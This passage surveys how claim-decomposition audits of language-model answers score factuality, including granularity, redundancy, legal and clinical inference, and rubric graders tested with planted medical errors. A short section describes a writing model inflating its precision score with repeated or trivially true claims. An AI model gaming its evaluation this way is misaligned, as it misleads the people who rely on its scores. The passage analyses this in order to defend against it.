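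*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) still requires claims to be atomic and uses grammar to decide where splitting stops. Under its rules, a claim needs splitting if, for example, it contains two clauses that each have a subject and a verb. The sentence about plastic bags has only one verb, so it already counts as atomic. The choice of rule affects the score. If only California had banned the bags, the sentence would score 0 percent precision as one claim and 50 percent as two.

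An auditor can therefore leave atomicity out of the quality tests but still has to choose how finely the list divides the text (its granularity). Precision is a proportion of claims, so a detail with its own claim counts for more than one grouped with others in a single claim.

### Finer pieces against fuller context

Suppose a text about Oakfield Clinic contains the sentence "In 2019 it treated 4,000 patients, not counting emergencies." Everything is right except the year, which should be 2018. A fine split gives four claims:

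- It treated patients.
- It treated 4,000 patients.
- The figure is for 2019.
- The figure leaves out emergencies.

A claim checker that interpreted all four claims correctly would reject only the third, for a precision of 75 percent. But none of the claims includes the clinic's name, and the checker could reject the second if it finds a total that includes emergencies.

Adding context solves that problem but can repeat an error across claims. The list might become "In 2019 Oakfield Clinic treated 4,000 patients" and "Oakfield Clinic's figure of 4,000 patients for 2019 leaves out emergencies." Both claims now contain the wrong year, so both are false and precision is zero. Tran and colleagues prove that, for some sentences, certain details have to appear in more than one claim if every claim must be atomic and also carry all its own details.

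*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes the tension between splitting text into separate claims and adding context to them, and measures its effect on factuality scores. In one example, a sentence from a model-written biography of Quentin Tarantino wrongly calls him a leading film director of the 1930s. Splitting the sentence gives three claims, two of them true, for a score of 67 percent. Adding context to those claims lowers the score to 0, because each one now mentions the 1930s and is false. Adding context before splitting gives four claims, three of them true, for a score of 75 percent, because the added phrase "an American filmmaker" becomes a claim of its own.

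The researchers then rescored biographies, written by 12 language models, that Min and colleagues had released. The average score was 33 percent when they only split the text into claims and 46 percent when they also added context to each claim. In their own method, DnDScore, the claim checker receives both the short claim and the fuller version but checks only whether the short one is true. Its average scores ranged from 42 to 62 percent, depending on how the researchers prepared the claims.

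When Wanner and colleagues compared short claims with their fuller versions, about 16 percent of verdicts changed from false to true and 3 percent from true to false. Most of the changes came from claims that were too vague to check, and nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun with a name. Added context can also be wrong. In one case it gave a Mexican wrestler another wrestler's real name, and a true claim about his career was judged false. DnDScore still accepted that claim because it judged only the short version. The researchers compared the methods with one another and not with human labels, so the methods' higher scores aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

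### Keeping details attached: TriQua

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep both the small pieces and their context. Their system records a core statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time and scope as separate qualifiers. The sentence about the clinic would become "Oakfield Clinic – treated – 4,000 patients", with the qualifiers "time: 2019" and "excluding: emergencies". The claim checker evaluates them together and marks the part that is wrong. The core statement and the two qualifiers each count as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, two of the three units are correct and the score is 67 percent.

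On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the language model it used. VeriScore's differed by 8.7 to 9.0 points. When the researchers scored each statement and its qualifiers as a single claim, TriQua's error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the partial credit that separate scoring allows. The human scores were shares of atomic claims, which favours a method that counts small units.

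TriQua doesn't entirely remove the tension between keeping claims faithful to the text and making them clear on their own. On a set of longer answers on subjects such as business and virology, a model judge found that 98.5 percent of TriQua's claims followed from the text, compared with 97.0 percent of VeriScore's. But only 95.4 percent of TriQua's claims were clear on their own, compared with 98.0 percent of VeriScore's. VeriScore sometimes made its claims clear by adding context that wasn't in the text.

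### Training a model to split: Distill and Align

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train a model to choose how finely to split text into claims. The model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, finds the checkable content in each sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, and notes relations such as cause or time before splitting it into claims. They first trained it on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model, and then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The GRPO reward has three equal parts: one for correct format, one for claims that lead the claim checker to the right verdict, and one from a language model that marks the claims against a checklist.

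The researchers measured the accuracy of the resulting verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported text. Across six test settings, their decomposer scored 71.8 percent with an average of 8 claims per text. FActScore's splitting instructions scored 65.5 percent with 23 claims, and VeriScore's scored 69.8 percent with 8. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 71.1 percent when given the new instructions without training.

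The checklist matters because the claim checker's verdicts alone are a poor guide. When the researchers trained the model only on format and verdicts, it produced fewer, coarser claims. Its macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 percent on biography sentences like those in training, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 percent on general-knowledge answers. The full method reached 73.2 percent on the biography sentences and 67.2 percent on the general-knowledge answers, where it remained slightly below the untrained model. However, the checklist lets a learned judge help shape the audit. If that judge tends to miss the same errors as the judge under test, the claim list could leave out errors that the audit is supposed to find.

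### Repeated and trivial claims

A list can also raise the score by including the same fact twice or adding facts that nobody would dispute. Suppose a text yields 10 claims and the evidence supports 8 of them, for a precision of 80 percent. If the decomposer also lists paraphrases of 5 supported claims, precision becomes 13/15, or 87 percent. If it then adds 5 trivial claims such as "Warfarin is a drug", precision reaches 18/20, or 90 percent. The text still contains the same two unsupported claims. In general, r extra supported claims change the score from S/T to

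(S + r) / (T + r)

which is always higher unless the score was already 100 percent. Paraphrasing the two unsupported claims instead would lower precision to 8/12, or 67 percent.

*Core* (2024) describes how a writing model could inflate its precision score by making vague, obviously true statements or by repeating what it is most likely to get right. It proposes keeping only claims that are informative and unique. Without such a filter, a model that learns to add safe details could gain ten points of precision while making as many errors as before.

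Redundancy is common in practice. When Magomere and colleagues rated claim lists blind, by hand, FActScore's lists scored close to zero for uniqueness. Redundancy can still have little effect on precision. Wanner and colleagues applied Core's filter to their split-only lists, which cut the average from 43 claims per biography to 24 but lowered precision only from 33.0 to 32.3 percent. The filter had evidently removed supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions. Precision fell further, from 44.6 to 40.9 percent, when context had been added before splitting, because those lists repeated true background facts.

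Counts are much more sensitive to filtering. The split-only figures imply roughly 29 unsupported claims per biography before filtering and 16 after. An auditor who reports a count of false claims should therefore remove duplicates first, or one error could count several times.

### Better lists and better verdicts

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three automatic measures of a claim list. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims taken together entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text entails. The third measure, semantic entropy, penalises overlap. A program groups claims that entail one another and calculates

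H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of claims in one group. Four distinct claims have an entropy of 1.39, which drops to 1.04 if two of them overlap. A single claim has an entropy of zero.

Entropy also rises with the number of distinct claims, so a model can raise it by inventing claims. In Huang's tests, a small Llama model had by far the highest entropy, at 2.62, but only 11 percent of its claims followed from the text. A good list has to do well on all three measures.

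Huang used these measures as a reward to train a small decomposer. About 99 percent of its claims followed from the text, compared with 95 percent for a model forty times its size. But seven claim checkers were all less accurate at checking statements against documents with its lists than with GPT-4's. The best checker scored 74.7 percent when it checked whole statements, 73.3 percent with GPT-4's lists and 72.4 percent with the small decomposer's.

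Other studies find that splitting can lower accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the evidence needed to check them. The largest model scored 86.2 percent when it checked whole claims, 85.9 percent when TriQua split them and 83.6 percent when VeriScore split them.

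A statement usually passes only if all its parts pass, so one wrongly rejected part can make a true statement fail. If a checker accepts each true claim 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a true statement with four parts will pass only 81 percent of the time.

The type of text matters too. Tran and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model to check claims whole, after FActScore-style splitting and after splitting with their own system:

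| Test set | Whole claim | FActScore-style split | CREDENCE split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 54% | 75% | 80% |
| LIAR-PLUS (political claims) | 51% | 58% | 67% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| FEVER (claims from Wikipedia) | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| CovidFact (claims about COVID-19) | 69% | 49% | 71% |

Scientific claims often combine several findings. In one pair from SciFact, both claims correctly report two effects of a gene variant, but one adds that the variant delays the loss of certain neurons and the other that it causes the loss. The checker accepted both claims when they were whole and rejected the false one only after they were split. Some of the large gain on SciFact may arise because splitting makes a verdict of "false" more likely. Tran and colleagues describe a rule under which one refuted part refutes the whole claim, and 124 of the 188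 test claims were false.

The evidence supplied with each claim may explain some of these mixed results. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences that settled each one. Splitting clearly helped when the model received those sentences with the claim they concerned. It didn't help, and often hurt, when the model received all the evidence for the original rumour with every claim. Mislabelling the smaller claims also led to errors in the final verdict, although labelling a claim "unverified" did less damage than giving it a confident but wrong label.

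Most of these tests used short statements, with one verdict for each. Long answers need some splitting because a checker can miss a few errors among many true statements. DyDecomp, the method introduced in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), trains a model to decide when to split, using the claim checker's confidence as the reward. When Magomere and colleagues ran it on long Copilot answers, it produced fewer than two claims per answer on average and caught 8 percent of the answers labelled unsupported. Their own decomposer produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50 percent.

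## Legal and clinical reasoning that does not survive splitting

A claim-by-claim check assumes that a text is true if all its claims are. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating a sentence as equivalent to its smaller facts joined by "and", so that a source supports the sentence exactly when it supports every fact. This works well for short factual statements. The researchers told reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to split a statement, look for evidence on each part and combine the verdicts. Accuracy at detecting unsupported statements rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

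Legal and clinical texts also join facts with words such as "so", "unless" and "because". An error in one of these connections isn't in any single fact, so checking the facts one by one can miss it.

### True claims and a false conclusion

A lawyer's memo about an unpaid consultant reads:

> Contracts for the sale of land must be in writing. This was an oral six-month service contract. So it is unenforceable.

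A statute supports the first claim and the client's file supports the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the contract had nothing to do with land. (Most American states also require writing for contracts that can't be performed within a year, but six months is short enough.)

No statute or judgment mentions this contract, so a claim checker that only compares claims with legal sources will label the memo's conclusion "not found", and precision will be 67 percent. If the decomposer instead drops the conclusion as opinion, precision will be 100 percent. Neither score reflects the mistake, because a memo that correctly applied the same rule to the oral sale of a field would get the same two scores.

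In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness by building false texts out of true statements. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. In one example, the new order makes a woman's outing with a friend look like the cause of violence that actually happened before it.

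On summaries of stories, FActScore running on GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance, with a true summary having a 50.5 percent probability of outscoring a false one. That probability was 64.2 percent when the same model read each summary whole and gave it one score. The holistic judge therefore beat the claim-level audit here, though neither was reliable. Splitting a patient's history into claims can cause the same problem. "She took amoxicillin and developed a rash" suggests an allergy and "She developed a rash and took amoxicillin" doesn't, but both split into the same two claims.

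### Qualifications and borrowed statements

Splitting can drop a condition or an exception. In a legal answer, "A tenant may withhold rent if the landlord has ignored a written request for repairs" can become "A tenant may withhold rent," which makes a correct statement look false. Splitting can also hide an error. If a chatbot writes that metformin, a diabetes drug, is suitable *even if* the kidneys are failing, the split may keep only the claim that metformin is suitable, so no one checks the dangerous part.

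*VeriFact: Enhancing Long-Form Factuality Evaluation with Refined Fact Extraction and Reference Facts* (2025), unrelated to the hospital-record system of the same name described earlier, reports a manual analysis of 451 claims extracted by SAFE. Some claims lacked a condition or one side of a comparison. The lists of claims also left out relations between sentences, such as cause or order in time.

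Splitting can also remove negation and hedging. The annotation guidelines in *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset about splitting clinical notes, use the example of a scan report that finds "no evidence of pneumothorax" (air around the lung) and more fluid around the left lung than before. Their example of an incomplete list of claims contains only "No pneumothorax" and "There is a pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). The list omits the side and the increase, and it replaces "no evidence of" with the more certain "no". In a legal memo, "The employer may be liable" can become "The employer is liable", and "The court did not decide whether the clause was void" can become "The clause was void."

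Writers include some statements only to reject them. A doctor making a differential diagnosis lists possible causes and rules them out, as in "This could be a heart attack, but two normal blood tests make that unlikely." If splitting this sentence produces the claim "The patient is having a heart attack", the audit will count an error the doctor never made. A lawyer likewise raises and rejects a possibility in "One might apply the two-year time limit, but that limit covers only injuries."

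A text can also report a view without adopting it. A clinical note may record that the patient blames her tiredness on a vaccine, and a memo may record that the landlord argues that the tenant gave up her right to notice. Keeping "the landlord argues that" in the claim prevents a false alarm, but the claim then passes even if the memo later treats the landlord's argument as law. Taranukhin and Shwartz would accept a losing argument in a legal answer if the answer states the current law accurately, presents the argument as an argument and discloses the authority against it. An auditor has to read several claims together to apply this test.

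### Conclusions that depend on the whole case

Many of the most important statements in a memo or a clinical letter appear in no source because they concern one person. For example, a clinician may advise Mrs Larsen to stop her warfarin five days before her operation, and a lawyer may conclude that the late-payment clause in her lease is a penalty. If auditors label such conclusions "not found", writers can score higher by reciting general rules without applying them. An answer with 12 supported claims and 4 sound conclusions labelled "not found" has a precision of 75 percent, and deleting the conclusions would raise it to 100 percent.

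Other conclusions require weighing facts against each other. In a custody case, a judge may have to weigh a child's close bond with her father against the stability of her present school. A doctor deciding whether to give a blood thinner to a frail man with an irregular heartbeat must weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. Every statement about the family or the patient may be true even though the writer has given one factor far too much weight. An audit can check the factors, but usually no claim in the list states how much each one counts.

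Another fact can also overturn a reasonable conclusion. A signed contract normally binds the signer, but it may not if she was 15. Fever and a cough after a week in bed suggest pneumonia, but a scan may show a blood clot in the lung instead.

A decisive omission leaves out a fact that would defeat the conclusion. A letter might recommend sumatriptan because the patient has migraines, simple painkillers have failed and the drug often works. All of that can be true, but the advice is dangerous if she had a heart attack last year. A memo might accurately describe a builder's breach and the client's loss, then advise her to sue, even though the time limit for suing passed in March. Omissions never lower precision, but these make the conclusion wrong as well as incomplete.

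Recent models make errors like these. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 200 low-scoring legal case analyses. Common faults included omitting facts that affect how the law classifies a case and failing to follow the required order of reasoning. Some answers also confused general rules with special ones. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of language models lost some of the facts in news articles as they discussed them. Even when many facts survived, they could mislead a reader if the missing ones were caveats, conditions or opposing evidence.

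### Defeasible inference

An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable on the known facts but new facts could overturn it. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) studies how such inferences relate to the atomic claims inside them. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The study used everyday scenes from image captions, not legal or medical text.

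In ordinary inference, the verdicts on single claims determine the verdict on the whole statement. A statement follows from the evidence only if all its atomic claims do, and the evidence contradicts the statement if it contradicts at least one of them. Otherwise, the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts the statement. Even with these strict rules, all six models tested were less accurate when they judged statements claim by claim than when they judged them whole. GPT-4o classified 88.5 percent of statements correctly when it judged them whole, and 81.9 percent when researchers combined its verdicts on single claims.

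Defeasible inference has no such rule. The researchers used 1,761 examples, each with a scene, a guess about it and a new fact that makes the guess more or less likely. They rated the new fact's effect on each atomic claim in the guess from −2 (strongly weakens it) to +2 (strongly strengthens it).

In one example, a man with a mallet and chisel stands next to his sculpture, and the guess is that he is trying to finish it for a church. A new fact, that he has just struck the granite for the first time, makes the whole guess less likely. When the guess is split into claims, the fact's effect is rated −1 for the claim that he is trying to finish something, +1 for the claim that the object is a sculpture, and 0 for the claim that the sculpture is for a church. These ratings sum to zero, so neither adding nor averaging them gives the right answer. In other examples with mixed ratings, the new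 fact strengthens the guess.

Models again did worse on single claims than on the whole guess. GPT-4o judged the effect correctly 92.6 percent of the time for the whole guess and 77.2 percent for single claims. Part of that gap arose because the questions about single claims had a third possible answer, "no effect". Even when GPT-4o misjudged the claims that mattered most, it got the whole example right 75.5 percent of the time, so a correct overall verdict is weak evidence that a model got the reasons for it right.

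### MedSNIP: keeping linked claims together

One repair is to leave closely linked claims in one piece. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, call these larger pieces snippets. For each atomic claim, an annotator asks whether the claim alone contains enough information to show if it is medically correct. If it doesn't, the annotator merges it with the claims that supply the rest. Six patterns guide the decision:

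| Pattern | Example | Decision | Snippets | F1, separate claims | F1, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of properties of one subject | The safe dose of Advil depends on age, weight and overall health | Merge | 1,008 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Causal or conditional chain | Clozapine is for patients whose schizophrenia has not responded to two other drugs | Merge | 225 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Conclusion with its premises | "Option B is correct", plus the treatment that option B names | Merge | 321 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
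| Fact that stands alone | A platelet count of 119,000 is normal (a false claim) | Keep separate | 617 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Change of topic | A drug's ingredients, then the risk of an overdose | Keep separate | 39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Distinct facts about one subject | Two unrelated facts about the same drug | Keep separate | 314 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The F1 scores measure how well GPT-5.4 detected false statements. They combine the share of false statements it found with the share of its warnings that were right.

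The dataset contains 276 answers written by language models, about half to consumers' health questions and half to clinical vignettes, which are exam-style descriptions of a patient. Physicians had already labelled the 5,755 atomic claims in these answers true or false. Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped the claims into 2,524 snippets, using the same rules for both kinds of answer. Lists make up 58 percent of the snippets from consumer answers. Conclusions grouped with their premises make up 17 percent of the snippets from vignette answers, compared with 7 percent from consumer answers. Causal and conditional chains make up about 9 percent of the snippets from each.

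Each snippet has one label for whether it is correct in general and another for whether it is correct for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differ for 124 snippets, most of them in the vignettes. Annotators agreed less on the second label (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) than on the first (0.66).

All six models detected false statements better in the human-made snippets than in separate atomic claims, and GPT-5.4 improved most, from an F1 of 0.32 to 0.43. Among the patterns that call for merging claims, causal and conditional chains gained most. When the researchers instead rewrote each atomic claim to be clear on its own, without merging, those chains showed only a quarter of that gain, so most of it came from keeping the links between claims.

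Automatic grouping was less successful. With the method closest to the annotators' own, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and four of the other five models did worse than with separate claims. Grouping also made little difference on two other datasets, where the texts were only one or two sentences long.

The human-made snippets may make the method look better than it is. Annotators could see the physicians' labels and were instructed to separate a lone false claim from the true ones around it. An auditor of a new answer doesn't know in advance which claims are false.

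F1 may also favor snippets, because it tends to rise when false statements are more common. About 14 percent of snippets were false, compared with 6.5 percent of atomic claims in consumer answers and 10 percent in vignettes. A claim checker that catches 60 percent of false statements and wrongly flags 15 percent of true ones has an F1 of 0.36 if 8 percent of statements are false and 0.48 if 14 percent are.

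The claim checkers had no outside evidence in most of the tests, so the results also depended on what the models had learned in training. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, its F1 on the test answers rose only from 0.49 to 0.50. F1 reached 0.55 when GPT-5.4 gave verdicts only if it was highly confident, but this left 39 percent of the snippets without a verdict.

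Snippets reduced the number of pieces to check by 56 percent. The total cost still rose by 19 percent when GPT-5.4 did the grouping, because the grouping was expensive, but fell by 34 percent when a small open model did it.

Larger pieces also change the claim checker's task. If the three sentences about the oral contract form one piece, the checker has to decide whether the legal argument works. The audit was meant to avoid that kind of learned judgment, although the length and tone of the rest of the memo still can't affect the checker's decision.

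### Claims that keep their conditions

A smaller change is to keep each condition inside its claim, as MedScore does. The annotation guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) count "If X, Y" as one claim. A guideline or statute can state the whole conditional, so the claim checker only has to compare a statement with a source. This adds less learned judgment than the other repairs, although the decomposer has to recognise which words matter.

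*Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill on 1,191 claims from 60 health videos. Annotators marked features such as whether each claim was causal or conditional and whether the speaker hedged it or attributed it to someone else. Language models identified a claim's topic and stance well but were much worse at assigning these finer labels. An auditor who relies on a model to preserve conditions and hedges should therefore check a sample by hand.

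The contract memo states its rule and its facts in full. The error is in the step from them to the conclusion, so keeping conditions when splitting the text into claims doesn't help.

### Checking the inference itself

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check each step of an argument against what came before it:

1. A language model translates the step into formal logic.
2. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, tests whether the step follows from the earlier statements or contradicts them.
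3. If it does neither, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, the documents or common sense.
4. A model acting as judge can then decide whether those premises are acceptable.

In the contract memo, the solver would report that the conclusion doesn't follow. The language model might then add "Oral contracts are unenforceable" as a common-sense premise, which would make the argument valid. The result would depend on whether the judge had enough legal knowledge to reject that premise.

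Feng and colleagues tested the method on questions about American tax statutes and biomedical abstracts. It approved the reasoning in 15 percent of the tax answers and 25 percent of the biomedical ones. Without premises supplied by a learned model, it approved 0.6 and 3 percent, so most approvals depended on what the model treated as acceptable assumptions.

The conclusion was right in 87 percent of the approved tax answers and 84 percent of the approved biomedical answers. The published figures imply that unapproved answers were right about 79 percent of the time in tax and 80 percent in biomedicine, so a failed check is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. These percentages measure only final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is bad.

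*LegalReasoner* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a learned judge scores each step of the reasoning towards a court's judgment instead of the whole text. The score depends on whether the step fits the facts, whether it follows proper legal logic, and how likely it is to lead to the right judgment. *LogicGraph* (2026), which compares model judges with formal proofs, gives examples of model judges accepting invalid steps and rejecting valid ones that skip some intermediate work.

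### Graphs of dependencies

A dependency graph records which claims support which conclusions. If the auditor finds a false premise, the graph shows every conclusion that depends on it. A plain list would still count each of those conclusions separately.

FactReasoner already builds a graph that links claims to retrieved passages and passages to each other. As Marinescu and colleagues describe it, the graph has no links from premises to conclusions within the answer, so FactReasoner wouldn't detect the error in the contract memo.

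Zheng and colleagues add one relation between claims, the order of events. Their method, DoveScore, calculates

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E is the share of claims about events that the source supports, D is the same share for descriptive claims, and α is the proportion of all claims that concern events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A text with eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all true, scores 100 percent on ordinary precision. If 30 percent of the event pairs are in the wrong order, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76 percent.

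On the reordered summaries, a true text had a 65.3 percent chance of outscoring a false one. That is far above FActScore's 50.5 percent but barely above the 64.2 percent for the model that read summaries whole. Order is also one of the simpler relations to check, since a source often states when things happened. A graph of legal reasoning would need a link from two premises to a conclusion, and someone would have to decide whether the premises justify the conclusion.

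### Legal data points

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, evaluate answers to questions about contracts. A language model receives the contract, the question and the answer, splits the answer into "legal data points" (self-contained pieces of information), and tags each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also adds points that the answer should have included and tags them missing. For example, it added to an answer about payment terms the missing point that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late.

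The share of correct points in an answer had a correlation with lawyers' ratings of 0.26 on the company's own contracts and 0.70 on a public set of 170 answers, 20 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the same model scored whole answers, using either of two methods, the correlation was below 0.1 on both sets. Splitting answers also seemed to help human raters. Two lawyers agreed on correctness for 88 percent of the public questions when they scored point by point and 77 percent when they rated whole answers. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed (54 and 53 percent).

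The method was less dependable at finding errors. Lawyers had marked only 24 of 2,144 points in one test as incorrect. After training on lawyers' tags, the best of three versions of a small model matched their tags 82 percent of the time but tagged no points as incorrect. A separate review looked at 212 tagging errors a larger model made. The most common fault was being too lenient about missing detail, which happened in 90 cases. Only 34 came from differences in how the model and the lawyers had split the answer.

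LeMAJ can flag omissions, which precision ignores, but it relies on a language model to judge what a good answer should have contained. The same model splits the answer and tags the pieces in a single step, so the method is closer to a detailed learned judge than to an independent audit. Most of the questions are about what a contract contains, so the results provide little evidence about whether LeMAJ would catch a bad inference. One of the four lawyers interviewed for the study said a reviewer should consider how separate provisions and definitions relate, which is easy to miss when tagging one point at a time.

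### Expert review of conclusions

Having a lawyer or doctor review the conclusions also brings judgment back into the audit, but not a learned model's judgment. Taranukhin and Shwartz would let a language model suggest labels for legal claims but require an expert to confirm them when the risk is high. They expect automated judges, and sometimes human annotators, to accept sources that are on topic but don't support the claim, or to overlook a condition that defeats the claim. An overly strict reader may instead reject a claim that follows from its source by a legitimate legal inference.

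Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree, so an auditor may have to choose which conclusions to have them review. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that lawyers could save up to half of their reviewing time by skipping answers that LeMAJ scores highly. But LeMAJ is itself a learned judge, and the lawyers would never see the errors it missed in those answers. Having them also review a random sample of the skipped answers would show how often those answers contain errors.

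An auditor can report the claim checker's results separately from the experts' judgments. For the contract memo, the auditor would report that sources support both of the claims they can settle, and separately that a lawyer reviewed the one conclusion and found that it doesn't follow.

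## Whether judges notice false claims in a finished text

Audits miss some faulty reasoning, but they are still worth running if learned judges overlook false statements that an audit would catch. Researchers can test for this before any training by adding one known error to a copy of a finished answer and having the judge score both versions. Nothing else differs between them, so any real difference in score has to come from the error. If the scores are equal, the judge either missed the error or gave it no weight.

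A common summary of such tests is the paired AUROC. If the original scores higher in a share W of the pairs and the two versions tie in a share T,

AUROC = W + T/2

A judge that always scores the original higher gets 1. A judge that ignores the errors, or guesses, gets 0.5.

### Planting thirteen kinds of medical error

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used this design to test rubric graders. OpenAI's model o3 answered 500 questions from HealthBench, along with questions from two other datasets that have rubrics. LiveMedBench draws on real cases that patients posted online, and HealthBench Professional contains tasks that physicians wrote about their own work. The researchers then planted errors of 13 types, which they had compiled from studies of medical language models and revised with clinicians. Each error went through four steps:

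1. Two models decide independently whether the error type fits the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medicines. Both models have to agree.
2. A third model edits the answer to introduce the error, without reference to the rubric.
3. A program checks the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the edit can remove or change at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six.
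4. Another model checks that the error is present, could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. An edit that fails gets one more attempt.

This produced 6,344 pairs across the three datasets. To find out whether the errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair with the edit highlighted, and each decided whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The answer was yes in 80.3 percent of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the edit replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers said yes, because aspirin can seriously harm children.

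The two reviewers agreed on 69.2 percent of the pairs. They disagreed most about fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage (sending a patient to urgent care unnecessarily). One edit attached an invented study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A doctor thought the invented study could sway the patient's consent, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing.

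### How rubric graders scored the errors

The most common outcome in all three datasets was a tie:

| Dataset | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, so an error has fewer chances to affect the score.

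The HealthBench grader probably detected the error in fewer than the 31.1 percent of pairs in which the altered answer scored lower. When Farrow and colleagues had the same model regrade the same answers on another day, 13 percent of the pairs changed between a win, a tie and a loss. If such random changes favour each version equally often, and if they account for all of the 11.2 percent of pairs in which the altered answer scored higher, the error itself lowered the score in only about 20 percent of pairs (31.1 minus 11.2).

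The results varied greatly with the type of error. The table gives the HealthBench scores next to the share of clinical reviews that judged such errors capable of changing diagnosis or management:

| Error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | Tie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advising a patient to wait when care is needed) | 100% | 73% | 24% | 0.846 |
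| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 34% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 39% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 42% | 0.675 |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 34% | 56% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20% | 70% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 20% | 69% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% | 73% | 0.541 |
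| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 67% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold or target | 100% | 16% | 72% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 0.516 |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | 0% | 67% | 0.335 |

The last row is based on six scored pairs, so it means little. The review figures are also rough because there were only nine pairs for each type, but every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error thought it could change the patient's care. A threshold error might give a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The rubric graders did little better than chance on both types of error.

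Wrong numbers are hard to cover in a rubric because its writers would have to predict every number an answer might contain. Physicians writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will almost certainly include a criterion about seeking urgent care, which explains why graders caught under-triage so much more often.

### Better graders and more specific rubrics

Comparing graders on the same rubrics can help show whether missed errors are due to the grader or the rubrics. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade 2,039 HealthBench pairs with the same rubrics. The AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For unsupported additional diagnoses, switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini raised the AUROC from 0.512 to 0.780, so the rubrics must have included information that a capable grader could use to detect these errors. For threshold errors, all three models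 scored between 0.537 and 0.549, which suggests a gap in the rubrics.

The researchers studied the effect of the rubric more directly with MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct and a hallucinated answer. These pairs differ throughout, unlike the planted ones. A language model wrote the hallucinated answers, and the correct ones come from the conclusions of research abstracts. On 490 pairs, three models graded both answers using three kinds of rubric:

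| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generic rubric for all questions | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics (fairly general criteria for each question) | about 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub's method (specific facts for each question) | about 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

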